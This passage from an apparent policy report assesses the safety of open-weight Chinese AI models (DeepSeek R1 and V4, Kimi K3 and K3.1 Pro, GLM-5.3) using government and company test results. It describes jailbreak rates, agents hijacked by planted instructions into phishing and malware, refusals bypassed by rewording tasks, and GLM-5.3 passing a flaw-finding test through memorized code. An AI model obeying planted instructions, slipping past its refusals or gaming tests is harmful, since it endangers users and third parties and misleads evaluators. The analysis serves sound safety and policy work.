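The last two rows contain the report's most important result. Jailbreaks got unsafe answers from DeepSeek's hosted R1 in about 4% of attempts, and from a downloaded copy in about 86%.

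DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing that number, but its summary greatly overstates R1's safety. DeepSeek calls the model's safety without the filter "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly true for ordinary questions and for a test in 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but it is clearly false for jailbreaks. DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about crime. R1 gave unsafe answers to only 6.6% of them with the filter, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model tested.

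The filter may also be weaker than its scores suggest. A message that contains none of the listed keywords never reaches the second step. DeepSeek attached its jailbreaks to questions it had already written, so the keywords were probably still there, but an attacker who knows about the list would try to avoid them.

The report has two larger gaps. Its tests all measure whether R1 gives an unsafe answer, not whether that answer would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Casper and colleagues also found that DeepSeek did not report testing a version of R1 deliberately retrained to be harmful, although DeepSeek itself names this danger.

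### Advice that only careful users will follow

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They also warn that further training could damage a public model's protections. They recommend that developers who offer R1 as a service add a filter like DeepSeek's, and they print the full review prompt so that others can adapt it.

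This is useful advice for a company that runs a customer service chatbot. It has a reputation to protect and probably doesn't want its chatbot explaining how to make explosives. Copying a tested prompt takes much less work than writing a new one, and the company can change the rules to suit its customers.

A person who wants the explosives plan has no reason to install the filter, and the MIT licence doesn't require one. So DeepSeek's advice can reduce accidents and casual misuse on other companies' services, but it can't reduce deliberate misuse by people who run R1 themselves. To reduce that, DeepSeek would have had to withhold the weights or make the model itself safer before releasing it. DeepSeek doesn't say in the safety report what result would have led it to do either.

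### The US government's tests

The US government published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025, the same month as the *Nature* paper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

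NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
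- **Ability:** The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Chinese government narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as the US models did.

The first two results differ in who is harmed. A jailbreak helps a user harm other people, while a hijacked agent harms its own user, for instance by obeying instructions hidden in an email it was asked to summarise. Hijacking should therefore be the main concern for a business that uses DeepSeek's models, while a government deciding whether the release endangers the public should worry more about jailbreaks.

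The third result counts somewhat in favour of publication. If V3.1 was well behind the best US models at hacking, a published copy gave attackers less help than those models could have. But those models were hosted, so their developers could monitor how they were used.

### Objections to the tests

The evaluation had both a political and a technical purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates DeepSeek lags* noted CAISI's caveats that the results were preliminary and the methods had known limitations.

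The angriest response came from Eric Hartford, who develops "uncensored" models that don't refuse requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes several complaints, some stronger than others.

He is right that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. The usual defence is that developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, but readers still have to trust CAISI. He is also right that sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China differs from running its weights locally, and that the tests found no back doors or spyware, though NIST doesn't claim in its summary to have found any.

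His complaint that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is wrong, because gpt-oss has open weights. His stronger point is that CAISI left out Llama and Mistral, which might have done just as badly. If so, the finding would be about open models in general, or about cheaper safety training, rather than DeepSeek in particular.

Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally. The DeepSeek models therefore ran without DeepSeek's filter, while hosted US models may have had theirs. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of the two companies' products, but it is the right comparison for deciding whether to publish weights.

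DeepSeek's own testing is the best evidence for CAISI's jailbreak result. DeepSeek reported 85.9% for R1 without the filter, close to CAISI's 94% for R1-0528. The two teams used different questions and jailbreaks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but DeepSeek had no motive to make R1 look bad.

### Later American evaluations

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, again on its own servers, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best US models. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models that were only about two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two whose questions CAISI considered unlikely to have been in the model's training data. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 scored an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

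CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It still called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The published evaluation covers ability and cost but not safeguards, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed R1's weakness against jailbreaks in V4.

Other evaluations provide some evidence on this. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with several models, including V4. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, but less often than V4 and the other Chinese models. Mistral's October refusal tests suggested a similar pattern for hacking.

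The US government has since restricted civilian federal agencies' purchases involving DeepSeek and its models, through an October order from the Department of Homeland Security described in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Brand and Lambert add that it is unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs. The order could protect agencies from hijacked agents, but it does not stop criminals from downloading the weights.

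### From V3.2 to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek kept releasing stronger models after the R1 safety report, but it did not routinely publish such reports. It promoted V3.2 with gold-medal results in mathematics and programming competitions. It released the V4 preview with its weights and advertised the model's ability to handle a million tokens at once. DeepSeek had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, so neither model had to meet a publicly stated limit on dangerous abilities.

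V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, followed on 10 September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that its weights were available under the MIT licence within a day of the launch. In its launch post, DeepSeek (2026) describes the model's design, speed, memory use and prices, but gives no safety results and no condition that the model had to meet.

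A safety test would have been especially useful for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek calls it the smallest of a new family but says it beats V4 Pro, the company's previous flagship, so a developer that safety-tested only models labelled "Pro" would have missed it. V4.1 Flash had the highest hacking score of any open-weight model in Mistral's October comparison, and Moonshot later included it in a test of whether models could write working exploits.

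Four days after the launch, DeepSeek began sending all requests for its hosted V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. In October it updated V4.1 Flash and said the new version completes tasks faster (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*).

DeepSeek's stated reason for opening V4.1 Flash is to get the model used more widely. In the launch post, the company promises to help the open-source community run it and to try various ways of expanding its deployment. It also invites organisations with about 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster to get in touch.

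DeepSeek could use that invitation to give its earlier safety advice more effect, by asking large hosts to run a filter in return for technical help. The filter would then cover the many users who rely on hosts because they can't afford the hardware for a model this size.

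## Moonshot: a government test before release and a stated limit on hacking ability

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, has come closer to stating a release criterion than xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also removed hacking material from the model's training and reported how much difference that made. Three months earlier, British and American government testers published results for its previous model, Kimi K3, four days before the weights came out. Although Moonshot has not signed the Seoul commitments, it has gone further on hacking than some companies that did.

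### The K2 models

Moonshot published K2 in July 2025. According to the vendor blog Miraflow, the main releases that followed were K2 Thinking in November, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April.

The US government's testers at CAISI published their evaluation of K2 Thinking in December 2025, five weeks after the model came out. They called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but its hacking results were mixed. On CVE-Bench, a test built on real software flaws, it scored 50.5%, ahead of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at 42.2% and well behind Anthropic's Opus 4 at 66.7%. On Cybench it scored 40%, below gpt-oss at 49.5%. An attacker choosing between downloadable models would have gained little from K2 Thinking. The model also seems to have attracted little interest in general, with less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss in its first month.

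### K3 and the joint assessment

K3 was a much bigger step. Moonshot opened the hosted version on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that day that Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. If it had been equally close at hacking, anyone could soon have downloaded a model nearly as good at hacking as the best in the world.

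Kimi K3 was well behind the American models in hacking ability. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. The 76% average for the American models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

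| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. The early steps are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The model then has to read and write memory at will, and after that take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run anything on the target. K3 never reached the last step, so its 32% score came entirely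 from the earlier ones.

The simulated attack targets a company network of about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3 reached step 17 on average, so it probably completed less than half of the work.

K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it in either test. This is surprising because K3 refused 94% of malicious hacking requests in Mistral's October comparison. A likely explanation is that K3 refuses requests that sound criminal but carries out technical tasks given to it as an agent. Someone planning an attack would soon find wording that K3 accepts.

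The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A criminal who can't get around them might get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

### How much the assessment can support

UK AISI and CAISI called their work preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a planted route through it. The model began with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in.

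One success in ten is also a very rough measurement, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even at 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least one.

The weights were not yet public at the time of the government assessment, which describes no tests of a version fine-tuned for hacking. Irregular, a security company, later ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested that solved a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real targets. Irregular's results are consistent with the government's. K3 did better than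 any earlier open-weight model Irregular had tested and clearly worse than the best closed models.

On this evidence, publishing K3 was defensible. The model made attacks on weak networks somewhat easier but could not write the most serious kind of browser exploit. However, Moonshot did not base its decision on this evidence. It set the release date before the results appeared and did not say what result would have made it wait. Mistral later did the same with Large 4.

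The test also went out of date quickly. Three months later, more training had given Moonshot a model that was far better at writing exploits. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had relied on distillation, training it on the outputs of stronger models. That may be part of the reason. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation in February, according to Miraflow.

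### A tighter licence for K3

K2's modified MIT licence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared this with the K3 licence, which no longer uses the MIT name. The new licence requires companies that sell access to AI models, and that earn more than $20 million with their affiliates in any 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. K2's revenue limit applied to a single month, so the new limit is twelve times lower for these companies.

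The change protects Moonshot's sales. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says the company needs others to host its models because US export controls limit its supply of chips, and that open weights let its influence grow even when it can't serve every user itself. Moonshot can still sell its own API and subscriptions. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's price.

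Moonshot could use those contracts to make large hosts watch for hacking and close the accounts of people who attempt it. But the clause Willison quotes requires only an agreement, and a hacking group running K3 on its own hardware would not need one unless it also sold access to models.

### Taking hacking material out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot launched the hosted version on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

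During that extra training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final polishing. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

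It then compared the result with a version trained on everything. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's scores for K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash:

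| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this, and Moonshot deserves credit for it. But the effect was small next to the growth in ability. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81.0%, while the released model still gained 47.7 points over K3's 33.3%. Without the removal, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so the filter reduced it by about a sixth. The result looks better for Moonshot when measured by failures, because the filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

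Even those 9.5 points may be partly due to chance. The four scores exactly match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if there were 21 tasks, the filter's whole effect is a difference of two tasks. Moonshot could settle this by publishing the number of tasks and repeating the comparison.

The remaining 47.7 points are harder to explain. If the two sources Moonshot identified had produced most of the hacking skill, removing them should have removed most of the gain. Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material, or a model that becomes very good at ordinary programming also becomes good at exploits. The second explanation seems more likely, since writing an exploit, like fixing a bug, means reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about how it fails and testing that theory repeatedly. If so, filtering can slow the growth of hacking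 skill in a coding model but can't hold it at a low level. Moonshot also had a commercial reason not to limit general coding ability, which it advertises. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### Outside tests of K3.1 Pro

The most important outside test came a month after the weights. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports attacks on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the one it had used for K3. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and UK AISI treats it as the frontier of closed models at that date. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the figures:

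| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside) | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (the model starts outside, facing one vulnerable website) | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (no planted route and no known weakness) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The differences are too small to show that either model is better. A successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in API fees. If failed runs cost the same, each success on the harder Doing Life network, where one run in ten succeeded, would cost about $420, which most criminals could afford.

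As with K3, these networks had no active defenders, and the model could set off alarms without consequence. The scores therefore overstate how well it would do against companies that respond quickly to alerts. UK AISI also did not test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot's own benchmark measures, so its results can't confirm the 81.0% score on that benchmark. Results can differ widely between exploit tests, as K3 achieved code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench.

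K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's tasks, even without a jailbreak. The testers used Moonshot's API, so the hosted service did not block these requests either. Moonshot can still ban accounts if it notices misuse. For anyone with a downloaded copy, the missing training data is the only obstacle to hacking seen in any of these tests.

### Which frontier Moonshot means

Moonshot's rule depends on the meaning of "frontier", which has at least two plausible interpretations. Its phrase "absolute frontier" suggests the best model, open or closed. Maier interprets it that way and reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin instead describes the aim as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

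The choice matters because K3.1 Pro passes easily when compared with all models, but only doubtfully when compared with downloadable ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy in every finished run, while K3.1 Pro never did. Among downloadable models, the results conflict. On Moonshot's exploit test, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and the unfiltered version would have scored slightly above it, but each gap is a single task out of 21. On UK AISI's networks, K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so by that measure its release did increase the hacking ability available in downloadable models.

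Moonshot almost certainly intended the first reading. It is the weaker rule, because a model can be worse at hacking than every closed model and still be the best tool that attackers can use without supervision.

Moonshot also has not named the test it would use to apply the rule, or said how far behind the frontier a model has to be. "We aim not to" is weaker than a promise. If a future Kimi model scored the same as the best closed model, Moonshot could publish it and argue that it had matched the frontier without extending it.

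### A limit that rises with closed models

A rule tied to the best closed model loosens whenever someone releases a better one. GPT-6 Astra can already compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. A future Kimi model that did the same slightly less reliably would satisfy Moonshot's rule, although its weights would be far more dangerous than K3.1 Pro's. According to Faisal, UK AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

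Moonshot does not see this rise as a problem. According to Maier, it thinks hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that nobody has reviewed in years. The two positions are consistent if the goal is a delay. Companies with access to closed models could find and fix flaws in their software first, leaving fewer for attackers to use when an equally skilled open model arrived.

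This is a better argument than xAI's apparent practice of waiting until a model is old, because it ties the delay to what defenders can do in that time. But the old and neglected systems that Moonshot says open models will help most are also the ones whose owners take longest to install fixes. A hospital running ten-year-old software will not have replaced it in three months. Attackers can use K3.1 Pro against that software the day they download the model, whether or not anyone is auditing the software.

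The moving limit has one advantage. If closed developers slowed down or agreed to a pause, the frontier would stop moving, and Moonshot would soon have to stop too if it kept its word. The rule would then be stricter than "publish whatever is commercially useful". But it has no fixed ceiling if closed models keep improving, such as a commitment never to publish a model that can complete Zero Energy unaided.

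Moonshot's releases also affect other companies' decisions. OpenAI compared a harm-trained version of gpt-oss with several open-weight models, including Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. A developer could make the same comparison with K3.1 Pro today and justify releasing a far more capable model.

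### Could fine-tuning restore the ability?

The effect of filtering training data probably lasts, at least in part. The best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, with no loss of general ability.

Moonshot's filtering was weaker than that in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage, so that its models never learned the material. Moonshot started from K3, which had already finished pretraining, and filtered only what came later. K3.1 Pro could still retain whatever K3 learned about software flaws during pretraining. It mainly lacks practice, which is easier to add than knowledge.

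Hacking is also better suited to retraining than biology is, because a program can check automatically whether an exploit worked. An attacker can let the model try thousands of times and reward the successes. Public databases list many known flaws for the model to practise on. In biology, someone would have to run laboratory experiments to find out whether the model's advice was any good.

The main obstacle to retraining K3.1 Pro is cost. It is built on K3, whose weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, so training it further requires a large cluster and people who know how to run one. That rules out most criminals but not a government or a well-funded company, and either could pass the altered weights on. Attackers may also have little reason to retrain the model, because retraining that only undid the filter would raise the score on Moonshot's test from 81% to around 90%, and they might gain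 as much by giving the released model more attempts or better tools.

Moonshot could have measured this by fine-tuning the filtered model on security tasks and recording how much training it took to get back to 90.5%. In its work on gpt-oss, OpenAI had already shown how to run such a test. The result would be a much better measure of the published weights' safety than the 9.5-point difference, because it would show how hard the filter is to undo.

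### Biology

Moonshot's stated rule covers only hacking. The UK-US assessment of K3 and UK AISI's test of K3.1 Pro were also limited to hacking, so they don't show whether either model could help someone make a pathogen.

The rule would not transfer well to biology. Letting ability spread gradually makes sense for software because defenders can use the delay to fix the flaws they find. That reasoning, like Mistral's argument about cyber defence, does not work for a new pathogen, so a biological rule would need a fixed limit, whatever closed models can do.

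The filtering would transfer better, since the strongest results for it come from biology. Developers of specialised biological models already rely on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dangerous abilities, so filtering is no guarantee there either. In other experiments it cites, on small language models, filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as the models got larger. Those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and K3 has more than a thousand times as many, so the trend may not continue that far. Moonshot could test this by removing the most dangerous biology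 from the pretraining data of the next model it trains from scratch.

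## Z.ai: the GLM models of a Chinese Seoul signatory

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, unlike Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In August 2026 it held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks, citing safety, possibly the first time a Chinese lab had done so. By Z.ai's own figures, the model was much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight rival of that summer. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic warned that attackers could get past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

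### From "no regional limits" to a security review

Z.ai, which still uses the name Zhipu in China, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late June their price had risen more than 2,000%, KrASIA reported, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coding nearly as well as the leading American models. This gives the company a strong financial reason to keep releasing impressive models.

| Model | Released | Licence |
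|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosted 14 August 2026, weights 28 August | Z.ai's own |

The licence details for the first two come from vendor blogs, Digital Applied (2026) and Lushbinary, and the April date comes from TechBriefly (2026). Z.ai described GLM-5.2's licence as "no regional limits, technical access without borders", according to SemiAnalysis. The model was already good at hacking. CAISI rated its hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

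Two months later Z.ai wrote a licence with a security condition. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a close reading of the terms, anyone may run, fine-tune and build on the model. But a company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works.

This licence condition is at least about security rather than revenue or branding, but it covers a strange group. The hosts above $10 billion are companies like Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, while a small host that does no monitoring needs no review. (Moonshot's limit for hosts of K3 is $20 million, 500 times lower.) Z.ai would get more protection from a light review of every commercial host than from a thorough review of a handful.

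### The two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) describes the goal as limiting the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. Z.ai released the weights on the evening of 28 August, IT之家 reported the next day in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

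Despite the delay, subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model from the first day, 杨 writes. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that selected security partners meanwhile tested it in controlled settings, and that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

Trusted access works for a hosted model because the host can check who is using it. It is hard to see how it could work once the weights are published, since nobody verifies who downloads them. The programme would still serve its purpose only if the public weights were worse at hacking than the partners' version, and later tests of the public version give little sign that they are.

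Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in this way before. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight risks with Z.ai, so Wagner is not an independent observer, but his claim is plausible and the delay deserves some credit.

Still, two weeks is very short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and had not made that level of hacking ability available to everyone by August. Z.ai also set the release date before the evaluation was finished, then kept to it. The partners may have found nothing serious, or Z.ai may have fixed what they found, but outsiders can't tell because Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains no results from those two weeks. The card also doesn't name who approved the release.

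Z.ai had been working with Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu lab and other security teams to find software flaws. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that since GLM-5.2 the teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and had begun reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. Z.ai calls this red-teaming, but the teams were testing other people's software, so the results show how useful such work is to defenders and provide very little evidence of whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help an attacker.

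### What Z.ai reported about hacking ability

Z.ai was fairly open about how well the model hacks. These are its own figures, with those for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 as Baptista and Chen give them:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning a flaw into an attack) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
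| ExploitGym (attacks built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and K3 match those from the British and American government testers in July, which makes the rest of the table easier to believe.

How risky this release looks depends on which model it is compared with. GLM-5.3 is no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them, but it built nearly twice as many attacks as K3. K3 is the fairer comparison for judging what a criminal gains, because Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations. Of all the releases by these six developers, GLM-5.3 is one of the hardest to defend as adding little to what people could already download.

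The model card describes the hacking skill as "emergent" and says it grew "faster than we expected", but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise hacking tasks to get better at finding flaws. Even so, Z.ai may be right that much of the skill came from general coding practice. Moonshot removed hacking tasks from K3.1 Pro's training in October, and that model still improved enormously.

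According to the card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. With that training, Z.ai more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. GLM-5.2's weights have been public since June, so another well-funded group could attempt something similar with them. This is worrying for anyone who sets rules on release, because a developer's tests on the day of release measure only what its own training has brought out so far.

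The card reports no refusal rate, no test of whether the model would help with biological or chemical weapons, and no test of a copy retrained to be harmful.

### Anthropic's warning

On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, but added that defenders can benefit too.

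Anthropic also measured GLM-5.3's ability to exploit software flaws. The model produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. The gap is small enough to be chance. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, and confirmed in an isolated environment that the attack worked.

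Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3, so it benefits from a report that makes open weights look reckless and its own restricted access look wise. That is a good reason to look for other evidence. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI, the US government's testers, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI doesn't sell models, though it represents a government that competes with China.

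The warning is weaker where it contrasts GLM-5.3 with "other frontier models", which supposedly came with meaningful safeguards. K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it in the government tests in July. In Mistral's comparison, GLM-5.3 refused malicious hacking requests much more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Poor resistance to misuse looks common among open-weight models, and Z.ai's are not obviously the worst.

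Better refusals would not have solved the problem either, because further training can remove them. Anthropic's result shows that people can get around the model's existing refusals with a simple prompt trick, so they don't need to retrain its 753 billion parameters, which would take a lot of hardware and some expertise.

### Z.ai's side

Z.ai had conceded part of this in August. According to 证券时报, the company described three layers of protection: a filter outside the model that catches abusive requests, a check on the purpose of a task while the model works, and the model's own trained refusals. Z.ai said that only the third would still work once the weights were public. Few developers admit this so directly, but it means Z.ai published the weights knowing that it would lose two of its three layers. 证券时报 reported this account alongside Anthropic's findings and quoted no new reply from the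 company.

Z.ai's main argument, made at the launch, was that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers for access, Baptista and Chen report. It promised to audit selected open-source projects under its Open Source Shield initiative. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, as saying his engineers had tried the model for finding bugs and expected it to be "a boon for defensive security work" because of its low cost.

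This argument has some merit, because a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software was never likely to get a place in Anthropic's programme. But a hosted version of the model with cheap access and light vetting would help that volunteer nearly as much as open weights, and Z.ai had already built one.

Like the other side in this dispute, Z.ai makes money from the position it defends. It said that by 16 September 100 companies had connected GLM models to their security products and work, and that security had become the first specialist field in which GLM-5.3 earned revenue at scale.

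### Independent tests of the public version

The security company Irregular tested the released weights on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model at the time. The model broke into an application, used that access to reach internal services, and coordinated its work across several machines. So Z.ai's hardening in August did not make the public model refuse attacks presented as technical tasks.

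Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had used code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions.

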